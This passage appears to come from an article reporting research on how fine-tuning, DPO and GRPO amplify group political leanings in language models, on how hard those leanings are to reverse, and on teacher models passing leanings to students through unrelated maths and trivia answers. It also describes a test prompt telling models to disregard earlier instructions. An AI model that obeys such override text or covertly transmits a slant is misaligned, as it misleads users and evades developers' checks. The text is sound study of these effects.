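If 70% of the training answers come from Democrats and this score is 0.9, the model has amplified the imbalance by 20 points. On questions covered by the training data, all three models amplified the imbalance under all five training sequences the researchers tried. The same happened when the researchers used the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers, and when they diluted the opinions with other training data.

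The cause may be the same mechanism that corrects errors. If 70% of the rewordings of a question are labeled with the Democratic answer, a student that has to answer every rewording the same way will give the Democratic answer to all of them. On a contested question, this erases the minority view, and the labels don't show whether a question is contested or the minority is simply wrong.

Asking the models to reason before answering brought their leaning close to the mixture in the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning and multi-stage training that ended in DPO amplified the leaning most. Multi-stage training that ended in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rewards sampled answers relative to one another, amplified it least.

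Liu and colleagues then tried to remove a model's slant with further training. A second round of ordinary fine-tuning on a roughly balanced mixture of opinions worked for all the models, whatever their initial slant. DPO on a balanced mixture changed the models little, and strongly slanted ones needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to return to the middle. In some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture restored balance. A slant from an early round of feedback may therefore survive later rounds that are balanced.

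The slanted models were also less likely to change their answers in a test where the prompt told them to disregard earlier instructions and choose the other group's answer. Among models trained in two stages, those that were neutral after both stages changed 58% of the relevant answers, those that leaned Republican throughout changed 2%, and those that leaned Democratic throughout changed 14%. A developer who looks only for stable answers would therefore rate the most one-sided models highest. The study also can't show which answers are right, because its reference standard is what most members of a group chose.

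A model can pass on a leaning even through labels that have nothing to do with opinions. Liu and colleagues had teacher models with different leanings answer 5,000 questions from each of three sets, covering school mathematics, general knowledge and everyday reasoning, and trained smaller student models on the answers. In every combination they tested, students of teachers that leaned towards one group agreed with that group more than students of teachers that leaned the other way did. Checking a feedback model's verdicts on moral questions may therefore miss part of what it passes on, because its answers to arithmetic problems can also transmit its leanings.
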